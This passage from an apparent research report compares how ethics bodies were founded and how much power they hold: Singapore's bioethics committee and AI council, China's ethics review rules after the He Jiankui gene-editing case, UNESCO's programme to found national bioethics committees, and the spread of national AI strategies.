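| Ban trade in donated human tissue (2002) | Banned trade in eggs, sperm and embryos in 2004 and in other tissue from 2017 |
| Restrict the mixing of human and animal cells (2010) | Banned some experiments and required approval for others |
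| Forbid inducements to take part in research (2015) | Banned coercion, deception and intimidation, but not inducement |

The most important omission is the licensing body. The committee wanted a separate authority that included members of the public, but the government gave the licensing power to its own ministry. A national advisory committee may review the most sensitive proposals, but the Director-General of Health, a ministry official, decides. The rules are stricter than the 2002 advice on one point. Singapore Statutes Online's *Human Biomedical Research (Restricted Research) Regulations 2017* (2017) allow research only on embryos left over from fertility treatment, whereas the committee would have let scientists create some for research.

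The committee is still active. In October 2025 it published *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues Arising from Human Nuclear Genome Editing* (2025), which offers guidance to researchers, doctors and review boards.

### The AI council

In June 2018 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry, announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data. IMDA (2018) expected the discussion to help Singapore become "a hub for AI development and innovation", much the same ambition as in 2000. Industry had a more direct part in this council than in the first bioethics committee, which had consisted mostly of officials and academics. V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, chaired the council, and its 11 members included Google, Alibaba and Microsoft, along with local company leaders and consumer advocates, according to Channel Asia's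 *Singapore’s AI ethics council composition disclosed* (2018).

The government also set limits on the council's advice in advance. According to IMDA's *Singapore implements artificial intelligence governance and ethics initiatives*, the council was to help the government produce standards, guidelines and codes of practice for "voluntary adoption by the industry".

The best-known result is the Model AI Governance Framework, which the government launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. A company that follows it decides who is responsible for an AI system, how much control people should keep over its decisions, how to manage the data and the model, and what to tell customers. The right amount of control depends on how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. For example, an online shop can let a system recommend shoes by itself, but a hospital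 should have a doctor make the final diagnosis.

IMDA added a testing toolkit, AI Verify, in 2022 and made its code public in 2023. A company runs the toolkit on its own model to measure, for example, whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. The company also answers questions about its procedures and receives a report. The toolkit sets no pass mark, so a company with a poor result doesn't have to change anything. Singapore has since published frameworks for generative AI (2024) and AI agents (January 2026), and has set up an AI safety institute.

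These frameworks are also voluntary, and there is no sign that Parliament had made any of the council's advice compulsory by late 2026. Parliament has regulated AI in other ways. In October 2024, for instance, it banned deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns, a danger that politicians could recognise without an advisory council.

Singapore's leaders wanted a good international reputation in both biomedicine and AI but passed binding laws only on biomedicine. The difference may lie in whom they needed to impress. American and European drug regulators expect an independent committee to have reviewed a trial before they accept its data, so strict rules made Singapore's research more valuable abroad. Lam told Parliament that the bill's main requirements were already normal in developed countries. In 2018, by contrast, hardly any foreign customers asked whether an ethics board had reviewed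 an AI product, and the technology companies Singapore hoped to attract had little reason to ask for a law. A government that wants to look responsible may accept real limits if the people it needs to impress check for them.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed an open letter condemning the experiment and calling it a blow to the reputation of Chinese biomedical research.

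A month before the news broke, He Jiankui told the Associated Press that he thought the work was legal because no Chinese law specifically forbade it (Medical Xpress, 2019). Guidelines from 2003 did forbid it, and measures from 2016, listed in the Genetic Literacy Project's timeline, set out the duties of medical ethics committees. Investigators concluded that he had fabricated an ethical review. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, so the state could punish him without a new ethics law.

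On 24 July 2019 a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Caixin Global's *How China is sharpening ethics rules for scientific research* (2023) and a news report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society link the decision to the scandal.

The idea of a national committee predated the scandal, however. The bioethicist Zhai Xiaomei said in China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) that there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee, and the government's national AI plan of 2017 had already promised ethical norms for AI. China Daily's *Ethics standards developed for research on humans* (2018) reported that health officials in Shenzhen, where He Jiankui worked, said their new local ethics rules had been in that year's plan and had "no relation with other events", though the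 officials had an obvious interest in saying so. There is no clear sign that the government was planning the national committee before the scandal. The scandal most likely turned an existing proposal into a decision, much as Tuskegee did with Mondale's idea for an American commission.

A scandal about embryos led China to create an ethics committee that covers all of science and technology, whereas France created a separate national committee for digital ethics. China's committee has a group that specialises in AI. The committee mostly gives advice, such as its 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces and human genome editing.

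### Who needs a committee and who needs a second review

Ministries issue the binding rules in the Chinese system. A policy document from the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, made universities, laboratories and other institutions mainly responsible for reviewing their own research, with the science ministry in overall charge. The document, translated by the American research centre CSET as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, singled out AI as well as medicine and the life sciences. The detailed rules, available in English as AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, followed in 2023 and have been in force since 1 December of that year.

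Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work in fields such as medicine, the life sciences or AI must set up their own ethics committees if their research involves ethically sensitive topics. Each committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in ethics or law and people from outside the institution. It reviews projects that involve human participants, their personal data or laboratory animals, and other projects that could endanger health, the environment or public order.

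For the riskiest work, the institution's own approval is not enough. The rules include a list of research that also needs a second review by outside experts. Three entries concern AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect a person's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer what people think
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

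In China, a company that wants to build a system that decides which news stories millions of people see must first have its own ethics committee examine the plan. If the committee approves, the company applies to the local government or the ministry responsible for its industry, which appoints at least five experts from outside the committee. The experts normally have 30 days to assess whether the plan complies with the rules and whether its risks are reasonable. The company's committee must base its final decision on their opinion. The company can skip this second review if another regulator already has to approve the system and checks its ethics as part of that approval. This could exempt many of the most important AI products, because China's internet regulator has its own procedures for algorithms and generative AI.

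The rules forbid institutions from starting work without the required approval, going beyond what a committee approved or obtaining approval by fraud. They set no scale of fines but refer to other laws, under which an institution may have to stop the project, return public money or lose access to state funding. Serious cases can lead to prosecution under those laws. The risk to a company that ignores the rules therefore depends on which other law applies and whether an official decides to use it.

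### The AI rules of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft ethics rules specifically for AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* explains that companies and universities that create AI systems would have to set up an ethics committee or pay an outside one. The committee would check that the technology did not endanger lives or, in CSET's words, "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

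On 20 March 2026 ten Chinese government departments adopted the final version, called the *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. They published it two weeks later (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Reviewers have to consider human well-being, fairness and whether people can control and trust the system. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that they also examine how developers selected the training data. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) calls the measures the country's first dedicated rules of this kind and gives them two aims, helping the industry to develop and preventing risks. The word "services" in the measures' title may reflect the first aim, since the ministry in charge is also responsible for the industry's growth.

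It is too early to say whether anyone enforces these rules. On 9 May 2026 the ministry started a pilot scheme to establish professional review institutions, write at least five standards, and build technical tools and a database of cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Much of what inspectors would need was evidently still missing a month after the rules came out. No punished company or blocked AI project has become well known, as He Jiankui did in embryo research. Company committees may be quietly rejecting projects, but a company could also hold every required meeting and approve every project, which would be a case of Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends.

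### What binds the state

A law can severely restrict researchers and companies while barely restricting the government that passed it. Singapore's 2004 Act applies to the government. The 2015 law does too, but with large exceptions. The *Human Biomedical Research Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2015) protects the government itself from prosecution, but not the officials who work for it. The health minister can exempt any ministry from any part of the law, and may consult an advisory committee first but does not have to follow its advice. The minister also decides appeals against the health ministry's own orders.

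Most male citizens of Singapore are conscripted for two years into the armed forces or other uniformed services, usually between the ages of 18 and 21. The law covers studies of human performance and endurance, so it can apply to military experiments. Labude points out that the law treats unmarried people under 21 as minors, which gives most conscripts extra protection, including a requirement for a parent's consent. This limits what the state may do to people who cannot easily refuse, but a minister could remove the limit by exempting the defence ministry.

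Pritam Singh, an opposition member of Parliament, objected to the minister's powers and wanted a parliamentary committee to examine the bill. Lam replied that such powers were common in Singapore's laws and that the government had already consulted widely. Parliament passed the bill the same day.

China's rules apply to public universities and hospitals, so they restrict many people who work for the state. But they are aimed at people who develop technology, and do not obviously cover a police force that buys a finished facial recognition system. One of the three AI entries on the second-review list covers algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and it protects the government at least as much as it protects citizens. The national committee is not in a position to object, because since a reorganisation in 2023 it has been an expert body under the Party commission that directs science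 policy.

The He Jiankui case raised the question of who oversees the state's own role in research, and the new rules do not answer it. Investigators said that he had raised the money for the embryo experiment himself and had evaded supervision, but his career had depended on official support. A BMJ blog post lists research grants from Guangdong province and the science ministry, recruitment through a city talent programme and a nomination for a national award in 2018. The same ministry was later put in overall charge of ethics review, and nobody outside the Party and the government has the power to check how well it does the job.

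### Whether the laws would have come anyway

Both governments might have passed much the same laws without an ethics committee. In Singapore, this objection is strongest for reproductive cloning. As early as September 2002, Singapore's representative told a UN working group that everyone there agreed reproductive cloning should not be allowed (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Speech by Perm Rep in New York on Singapore's Position on Cloning*, 2002). Everyone who answered the public consultation agreed too, and Australia had already written a suitable law. The 2003 scandal gave ministers a separate reason to regulate research on patients.

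The objection is weaker for embryo research, on which Singaporeans disagreed. The committee consulted the religious groups, proposed conditions and gave ministers a position they could defend. Its advice also had some influence before there was a law. In 2004, after a company called Clonaid had claimed to be cloning babies, the health ministry could not yet cite a ban, so it pointed out that the committee's recommendation against cloning was well known to doctors and scientists (Singapore Ministry of Health, *MOH's Response To Clonaid's Claim On Cloning Babies*, 2004).

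In Heng (2021), *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Bioethics Advisory Committee 20th Anniversary*, Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, said that the 2004 Act incorporated the committee's recommendations and that the committee's work on review boards laid the foundations for the 2015 Act. An anniversary speech is bound to be generous, but Labude also traces several provisions of the 2015 Act to the committee's reports. The committee probably reached the third rung of the ladder, because it is hard to see where else the government would have got such a detailed compromise on embryos. However, there is no draft from before the committee's report that would settle the matter.

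China's health commission published draft rules on gene editing and other high-risk medical technologies in February 2019, five months before the Party approved the national committee. BioWorld's *Chinese regulators issue new rules after CRISPR scandal wake-up call* reported that the draft required government approval before such work could reach patients. The most severe new limit came from the national legislature, which changed the criminal code to make implanting a gene-edited or cloned embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison. That change has applied since March 2021. China's internet regulator also wrote binding rules for algorithms and generative AI under its own powers.

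The best counterargument is that a single review system for all of science came only after the national committee was formed, that none of these measures had created one, and that the committee's members may have shaped it. But the members do not publish their discussions or the drafts they comment on, so outsiders cannot separate their influence from the science ministry's. The Chinese committee's published guidelines are enough to place it on the first rung, but there is not enough evidence to place it higher.

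Neither committee is known to have stopped its government from doing something it wanted. The nearest test came in Singapore, where the committee recommended a licensing authority that included members of the public. The government accepted the recommendation but then made the health ministry responsible for licensing.

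## Bioethics committees founded with UNESCO's help

Singapore and China set up their ethics committees with their own officials and money. Many poorer states had help from UNESCO, which has recommended ethics committees to all its members since 2005 and sends experts to help found them. These committees are the most direct copies so far, because a single organisation recommended the form, drafted statutes and trained the members. Many of them have published little. Their governments may never have wanted much from them, or may have had no money to spend on them, and it is hard to tell which.

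### What Article 19 asks for

UNESCO's member states adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights in October 2005. Article 19 calls for "independent, multidisciplinary and pluralist ethics committees" to assess research projects on human beings, advise on ethical problems in clinical care, assess developments in science and technology and help write guidelines on them, and encourage public debate and education.

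One committee would struggle to do all of this well. A hospital committee can best advise a doctor on whether to stop treatment, while a ministry that wants advice on genetic testing needs a national one. The article asks for committees "at the appropriate level", so a country with good hospital committees and no national one could fairly claim to comply. UNESCO's programme has still focused on national committees.

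The article omits most of the features that made bodies elsewhere effective. It does not specify who should fund a committee, give any committee the power to refuse permission, or call on governments to respond to advice. The declaration is also not binding.

The first draft of the declaration already included national committees. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of 36 independent experts founded in 1993, did much of the drafting. Members of an ethics committee were therefore recommending ethics committees, which is what DiMaggio and Powell meant by normative pressure. Köhler, Reis and Saxena (2020), in *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees*, point out that low- and middle-income countries had nothing comparable to the European conference that helped new committees from 1992, so the declaration was their main encouragement to found committees.

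### From a fact-finding visit to three years of training

UNESCO created the Assisting Bioethics Committees programme to put Article 19 into practice. UNESCO (2017) describes the programme's steps in an evaluation that an outside consultant carried out with the agency's oversight office.

UNESCO first sends a mission to find out what a country already has, including ethics committees, people with training in ethics, university courses, laws and procedures for reviewing research. The country's national commission for UNESCO, which links the government to the agency, then invites interested organisations to meet, discuss what kind of committee the country needs and agree on a plan. Once the committee officially exists, a memorandum of understanding formalises the plan, and three years of support begin.

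In the first year, UNESCO trains the committee's members in working methods, trains its secretariat and helps build a collection of documents. In the second year, it covers bioethics topics such as research ethics and policy advice, and puts the new committee in touch with experienced ones. The third year covers specialised subjects that matter locally.

Teams of three international experts give the training without pay, and UNESCO covers their expenses. Most of them are current or former members of UNESCO's advisory bodies. In the years before the evaluation, the trainers came from Mexico, Canada, Belgium and Austria, although most of the committees in training were African. The evaluation found that too few trainers came from Africa, and that UNESCO's guidebooks were relevant but not adapted enough to individual countries. Using the same guidebooks and trainers probably makes the committees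 more alike.

The programme initially aimed to create committees in 12 member states. That number may only have been an estimate of how many requests the staff could handle. But a committee counts towards a numerical target whether or not the country has a problem that requires one, and the target gives staff a reason to encourage governments to ask. In its later budget documents, UNESCO similarly counted committees set up, countries supported and policy documents produced, but not laws or research projects that a committee changed.

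Gefenas and Lukaseviciene list 18 states that founded committees as a result of the programme. Eleven are in Africa, five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the other two are Oman and Malaysia. The list starts with Côte d'Ivoire, whose committee dates from 2002, before the declaration or the programme existed, so UNESCO can only have helped that committee later.

The dates suggest that UNESCO's priorities affected when states acted. Including Côte d'Ivoire, exactly 12 states had founded committees by the end of 2009, six of them that year. This may be a coincidence, or UNESCO staff may have been working towards that number. Only six more states followed by the end of 2015, and none did so in 2012 or 2013. In those two years UNESCO spent about $275,000 on bioethics activities, down from $1.33 million in the previous two, because the United States had stopped paying its dues. Eighteen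 cases are too few to prove much, and a government that wanted a committee might sensibly wait for free help. Still, the foundings seem to follow UNESCO's resources more closely than any wave of scandals.

### Ghana

UNESCO's *Meeting to discuss the establishment of the National Bioethics Committee* (2007) records two days of talks in Accra in March 2007. UNESCO's ethics director, Henk ten Have, told the participants that Ghana was the first country to enter the programme.

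The committee's main supporter in Ghana was the national commission for UNESCO. After UNESCO's previous General Conference, the commission had invited selected institutions to discuss the idea and had drawn up terms of reference. These included advising professional institutions and politicians, explaining bioethics to the public, and taking part in "international encounters on behalf of the country". Of the 12 Ghanaians listed as attending the talks in Accra, six worked for the commission or sat on its committees, and only one was a physician.

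The participants had local problems in mind. They asked who supervised the ethics of traditional healers and how to protect healers' valid knowledge. They also worried that a biosafety bill then awaiting debate in parliament ignored the ethics of genetically modified food.

On the second day, ten Have presented draft statutes for a ten-member committee. The draft gave six seats to institutions that had someone at the meeting, such as the Water Research Institute and the Environmental Protection Agency. The National Council of Churches and the National Chief Imam got one each, and the last two were for the life sciences and philosophy. There was no seat for the health ministry's existing ethics committee or for traditional medicine, although traditional medicine was the first local subject the participants had discussed. They wanted to include both. They also decided to contact Ghana's existing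 research ethics committees to find out what they did, a step that UNESCO's procedure places before planning a new committee.

The draft required the committee to have its own secretariat but named no source of funding for it. Someone asked whether UNESCO could help pay and was told no, and a Dutch expert on the visiting team suggested asking the Netherlands. The draft also had a blank where it should have named whom the committee would be accountable to.

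The participants disagreed about whether the committee should only advise or also have executive power, and postponed the decision. They were also willing to postpone full independence, although it is the first quality Article 19 lists. One speaker explained Mexico's view that independence was "not the most important issue" at such an early stage, and the participants put more weight on transparency. This was practical advice for a committee with no staff or reputation, but a body that depends on the government for its members and money may find it hard to become independent later.

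The record also includes a reason for choosing the committee's core members quickly: "so that UNESCO has a body to deal with". The remark may refer only to UNESCO's need for somebody to sign the memorandum. But it suggests that the committee would first serve UNESCO, which had recommended creating it, rather than a Ghanaian ministry seeking advice.

Ghana's bioethics committee was due to be inaugurated in 2007, but Gefenas and Lukaseviciene date it to 2009. There is little public evidence that it has influenced Ghanaian policy. In 2015, parliament and the health minister stopped planned trials of Ebola vaccines in the Volta Region in response to public alarm. The Food and Drugs Authority had approved the trials. Bioethics committees exist to consider this kind of research, but neither the approval nor the decision to stop the trials required the committee's consent.

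### Kenya

Kenya had more to build on when it founded its committee in 2008. Its science council had issued national guidelines for biomedical research on people in 2004, a year before the declaration, and research institutes with foreign partners already ran their own ethics committees.

In a 2008 article, the political scientist Adèle Langlois used documents and interviews to compare the declaration with national guidelines and practice in Kenya and South Africa. She concluded that its universal principles needed adapting to each country before anyone could apply them meaningfully. That fits the Ghanaian talks, where the declaration provided the reason to have a committee but contained little about herbal medicine.

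Kenya attached its committee to the science council, close to the officials who regulate research. Since 2013 Kenyan law has required researchers to obtain a licence from the council's successor, which also accredits the ethics committees that review their plans. A scientist who wants to test a malaria drug on children in Kilifi therefore has to satisfy an ethics committee before starting. These rules do constrain researchers, but UNESCO's programme deserves at most a small part of the credit, because the guidelines and the practice of review existed before it and foreign sponsors of trials wanted both.

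South Africa, which is not among the 18 states, set up research ethics oversight without the programme's help. Its National Health Act of 2003 created a national council that registers and audits research ethics committees. This shows that an African government could legislate for research ethics before UNESCO recommended it. It does not prove that a committee must originate domestically to work, because South Africa is much richer than Ghana or Kenya.

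### The 2017 evaluation

The evaluation reports that 19 new national committees were established in 2015, 11 of them in Africa. The 19 is almost certainly a cumulative total. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene also count 11 African states, but over the whole period from 2002. Only one of their 18 committees, in Comoros, dates from 2015. The evaluation calls founding a committee a lengthy political process, and the six people at UNESCO's headquarters who handled all its work on bioethics and the ethics of science could hardly have helped to found 19 in a year.

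The evaluation found the programme's effectiveness mixed. Many members left during the three years of training, so committees lost momentum and the training became much less useful. Afterwards UNESCO rarely had the money to follow up, although many committees still needed help with new technologies and draft laws. UNESCO also lacked a good way to ask committees what they needed, and some interviewees thought the experts chose too many of the subjects.

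Ministries sometimes competed to host a committee, and according to the evaluation, this caused friction among members. UNESCO preferred to put committees in ministries with a broad remit, such as education, while the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured health ministries. WHO's preference seems more common in practice, since Köhler and colleagues found that 48 of 87 committees were affiliated with a health ministry and ten with an education ministry. A committee in a health ministry is close to the people who run hospitals, but it may have less to do with research on crops or computers.

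Latin America did better than other regions and was the exception to the lack of follow-up. It was the only region where UNESCO had a field officer working full-time on bioethics, a specialist in Montevideo. Elsewhere, officers divided their time between bioethics and subjects such as youth policy, and most had no training in bioethics. The people consulted credited the region's success to the specialist, which supports the view that committees need continuing help. But Latin American countries are also richer on average than most African ones, so the specialist may not be the only reason for the region's success.

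These findings rest mostly on opinions. The evaluators sent a survey to 320 people who had taken UNESCO's ethics courses or committee training, and 76 replied. They also interviewed 27 people and surveyed staff and partners. Surveys and interviews are a reasonable way to learn whether training was useful, but they cannot show whether a committee changed a decision. After more than a decade of helping to found committees, UNESCO had still not set out how they were supposed to make a difference. The evaluators recommended that it write a "theory of change", an account of how the programme's activities should lead to results, but management replied that it could not afford the consultant this would require.

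### A growing circle of committees

The committees also meet at the Global Summit of national bioethics bodies. Representatives from 18 countries attended the first summit in San Francisco in 1996, and representatives from 100 attended the 2016 summit in Berlin. WHO has provided a permanent secretariat since 2004. At the 2010 summit, participants made it a priority to establish more committees, particularly in Africa and Asia.

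The summits give new committees contacts and examples that their own countries lack. They also make membership of an international community a benefit of having a committee. UNESCO's plan for Ghana's committee included the 2008 Paris summit in its first full year of activities. Attendance by 100 countries shows that these committees have spread widely, but a committee can send a delegate without ever having advised its government.

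Gefenas and Lukaseviciene, who support the international programmes, ask what the "real incentives" are for poorer countries to found committees. They warn that some may exist only to comply formally with a recommendation. They also doubt that topics from rich countries suit places where corruption and shortages cause more serious ethical problems than new technology does.

### What 87 committees said about themselves

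In early 2018, Köhler and colleagues, two of whom worked at WHO, emailed an online questionnaire in English to representatives of 146 national ethics committees to find out how the committees were doing. Eighty-seven replied, from 84 countries at every income level.

The typical committee had 15 members, met eight times a year and published two reports, opinions or recommendations. In 2017, 21 of the 87 committees made no ethics recommendations to their governments. Only 35 expressed no concerns about their independence, which is understandable, because governments appointed the members of 61 committees and directly oversaw 15. Thirty-one committees had neither issued press releases nor worked with broadcasters.

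The median committee had the equivalent of two full-time employees and thought it needed four. Of the 77 committees that answered the question about staffing, 12 had enough staff. About one in five committees with a secretariat said the secretariat's staff were unpaid.

Some national committees only review research projects, so a committee that made no recommendations may still have been active. In the same survey, the median committee reported contributing to one health-related law or regulation and one health policy. If these reports are accurate, many committees reach the second rung of the ladder, but a "contribution" could be anything from a decisive objection to an unanswered letter.

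The committees are probably in a worse state than the survey suggests. Those without a working email address or a secretary were less likely to reply, and those that replied assessed themselves. But some may have exaggerated their need for staff, since few organisations say they have enough.

Köhler and colleagues withheld the committees' names because the answers were sensitive. Without a promise of anonymity, a committee appointed by a minister might not have admitted to worries about its independence. But without the names, readers can't check whether most of the 21 committees that didn't respond were founded with UNESCO's help, or even whether Ghana's and Kenya's took part.

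### Opinions by region

Hummel, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide*, used public documents instead. They searched committees' websites up to November 2019 and found 124 committees in 100 countries and 1,108 opinions. They counted a document as an opinion only if it took a position on a bioethical question and was available in English, French or Spanish.

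They give the number of committees for Europe and percentages for the other regions, from which the remaining numbers can be worked out.

| WHO region | Committees | Opinions | Opinions per committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55 | 810 | 14.7 |
| Americas | 22 | 166 | 7.5 |
| Western Pacific | 14 | 65 | 4.6 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 8 | 37 | 4.6 |
| South-East Asia | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Africa | 19 | 14 | 0.7 |

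The average European committee published about 20 times as many opinions as the average African one, but two problems distort these averages. The committee count includes only those active since 2010, while the opinion count goes back to 1975 and includes opinions from closed bodies. This especially raises the American average, because the defunct federal commissions in Washington add opinions without adding committees. Counting documents also favours countries such as France and Belgium, which publish many short opinions, over Britain and Germany, which publish fewer, longer reports.

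Language barriers probably hide fewer opinions in Africa, where most states use English or French officially, than in the Arab countries and East Asia. Missing or outdated websites are a more serious problem for Africa, because an opinion that exists only on paper in a ministry is not counted.

European committees have also had more time to write opinions, but even if they were three times as old as the African ones on average, they would still have published about seven times as many a year.

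Hummel and colleagues found that 10 of the 13 committees in low-income countries focused on research, either reviewing projects or writing rules for them, while half of those in high-income countries worked on bioethics more generally. A committee that spends its time approving and rejecting trials will look inactive if it is judged by the opinions it publishes. Africa's average of 0.7 is therefore good evidence that its committees contribute little to published debate, but it doesn't show much about whether they constrain researchers.

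### Scarce money or borrowed origin

Köhler and colleagues attribute the committees' difficulties largely to inadequate funding, and much of the evidence supports them. In Hummel and colleagues' data, committees in high-income countries issued 970 opinions, about 17 each, while committees elsewhere issued about two each. Ghana's committee began without money for a secretariat. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when every country faced similar questions at the same time, 15 European committees published advice within two months of WHO declaring the pandemic. Committees in many poorer countries were much less visible.

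UNESCO's help went mostly to poorer countries, so the committees copied from abroad also tend to be short of money. Comparing rich and poor countries therefore can't separate the effects of copying from those of having little money.

Scarcity is less convincing as a complete explanation because the sums are small. The typical committee in the survey wanted about two more employees. That is a real cost for a poor country, but most governments could pay two salaries for something they considered important. Köhler and colleagues suspect that some governments agreed to found committees "perhaps under international pressure" and then did not commit enough resources. In such cases, the lack of money results partly from how the committee was founded. Rich states can also neglect copied bodies, as France did with its digital ethics committee.

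Committees can also charge for decisions that people need. Of the 74 committees that described their funding, 26 charged fees for reviewing research protocols, and 15 named these fees as their main source of income. A committee that depends on fees may hesitate to reject a regular customer's protocols. But the fees show that a committee can support itself where the government spends little on ethics.

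Money cannot solve every problem. Experienced people are hard to find where few universities teach bioethics, and those UNESCO trains may soon leave for better jobs. Politics can matter more than money or origin. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene mention Belarus, where the authorities imprisoned a scientist who had studied the health effects of the Chernobyl disaster. An ethics committee in such a state could have an ample budget and still not dare to discuss a public health threat openly.

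Köhler and colleagues think, based on European examples, that committees founded through a legal process are more likely to last, because such a process implies some public support. But the law may reflect political support rather than create it. Forty-six of the committees they surveyed rested on a legal act, so some that UNESCO helped to found may well be among those that last.

Lack of money therefore better explains why these committees publish so little, but some governments may never have provided the money because the committees were copied from abroad. WHO could test this without naming any committee by publishing the average staffing and output of the committees that UNESCO helped to found, alongside the averages for other committees in countries with similar incomes.

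## AI strategies and advisory councils since 2017

National AI strategies spread to almost 100 countries in under nine years, while national bioethics committees took more than three decades to reach 100. A strategy is a government document that sets out a country's goals for AI and how it hopes to meet them, usually through research money, training and some promises about ethics. Many governments also appointed a council to write the strategy or advise on carrying it out.

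*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories. Canada published the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed that year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had a strategy, rising to 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 were then in progress, and governments had called for five more. About 75 countries had no strategy published, in progress or called for, and many of them were small or poor.

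About 70 percent of the 95 countries had published a strategy by the end of 2022, so the release of ChatGPT that November can't explain most of them. By Faveri and Bhasin's count, about 12 countries a year published a first strategy from 2017 to 2020, and about nine a year from 2023 to 2025, which seems to contradict their statement that the pace increased particularly after 2020. Most governments in the early wave acted soon after prestigious states had, and before anyone could know whether the Canadian or Chinese strategy had worked. That fits competition or emulation better than learning, although governments may also have been responding independently to the rapid progress in machine learning in the mid-2010s.

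The totals depend on what counts as a strategy. Faveri and Bhasin list South Africa as having one. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Faveri and Bhasin probably counted an earlier South African policy framework as a strategy.

### What 74 strategies have in common

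Faveri and Bhasin closely read 74 of the strategies to compare their contents. They listed the goals, methods and principles they found, then recorded which ones appeared in each document.

| Element | Documents that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 |
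| Public consultation; a focus on legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that research and ethics have become baseline expectations for any credible strategy. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by a myth, a part that everyone assumes a proper organisation has. If a civil servant drafts a strategy without a passage on ethics, a colleague will probably point out the omission, whether or not anyone has a plan for acting on such a passage.

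The ethical element is easy to include because Faveri and Bhasin grouped ten themes under it, from privacy to the reliability of AI systems. They recorded only presence or absence, so one sentence counts as much as a chapter. The low figure for human rights understates how many strategies mention them, because it covers only those that make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin recorded mentions of human rights as a principle separately. The low figures for public consultation and legislation are more informative, because both would oblige a government to act.

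Like founding speeches, the shared wording is not evidence of motive. It is also not evidence of effect, because Faveri and Bhasin studied only the strategy documents. They did not record whether a strategy created an ethics council, and they leave open why the strategies resemble each other.

It is doubtful that the strategies are even converging on ethics. Under the definition Faveri and Bhasin adopt, policies converge when they move from different starting points towards a common position. If nearly all the strategies, including the earliest, endorsed ethical AI, they started out alike. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the yearly numbers are also too small to show much of a trend, with only three documents from 2017 and 18 from 2019. The sample leaves out strategies unavailable in English, which seems to exclude much of Spanish-speaking Latin America, including Chile.

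African national AI strategies match the African Union's more closely than European ones match the EU's. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's strategy as a template. That is plausible for Kenya, which published its strategy in 2025, a year after the African Union did. But Mauritius published its strategy in 2018 and Egypt its first in 2021, so the African Union may have copied from its members.

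### Registers that share a name

Public registers of the AI systems that governments use are a useful comparison, because they require departments to do some work. Das and Guha compared the fields that officials fill in for 16 national and international registers. For each pair of registers, they divided the number of fields in both by the number in at least one, so identical registers would score 1 and registers with no fields in common would score 0.

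Pairs scored 0.53 on average. All 16 ask for the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most ask for a description. Only two ask about risks, and only the American one asks how a person can appeal.

If governments copied whatever was current, registers founded at about the same time should be more alike. Pairs founded within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for other pairs. When Das and Guha shuffled the founding dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18 percent of the time, so the difference may well be due to chance. The registers didn't clearly group by region either. Chile's and Colombia's were the most similar, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's and a European one.

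Das and Guha found no clustering, and they would have treated it only as consistent with diffusion if they had, because similar registers, like similar committees, can arise independently. The lack of clustering does not rule out copying either, since a government can copy a famous register ten years after its launch. Still, governments evidently agree on having registers but not on what the public should learn from them.

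### How the advice travels

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Like the bioethics declaration of 2005, it is not binding. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and asks governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems. The 2005 declaration called for ethics committees, but the AI recommendation only encourages states to consider an independent AI ethics officer or another oversight mechanism.

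UNESCO puts the recommendation into practice through readiness assessments. A national expert completes a long questionnaire on a country's laws, society, research and education, economy and technical infrastructure. UNESCO and the government then consult officials, companies, academics and civil society, and publish a report with recommendations. By 2024 UNESCO was working on assessments in more than 50 countries.

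The number of participating countries measures activity rather than influence, as it does for UNESCO's bioethics programme. It would be more useful to know how many of the reports recommended a new national body and how many governments then founded one. Neither Faveri and Bhasin nor Schwab and colleagues provide either count, so the assessments' influence on new institutions has to be judged country by country.

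The consulting firm BCG and Japan's aid agency, JICA, also run a joint programme that helps partner countries design AI strategies, and they published *Building Blocks for National AI Strategy and Implementation*. The programme closely fits DiMaggio and Powell's description of consultants as Johnny Appleseeds who spread a few organisational models.

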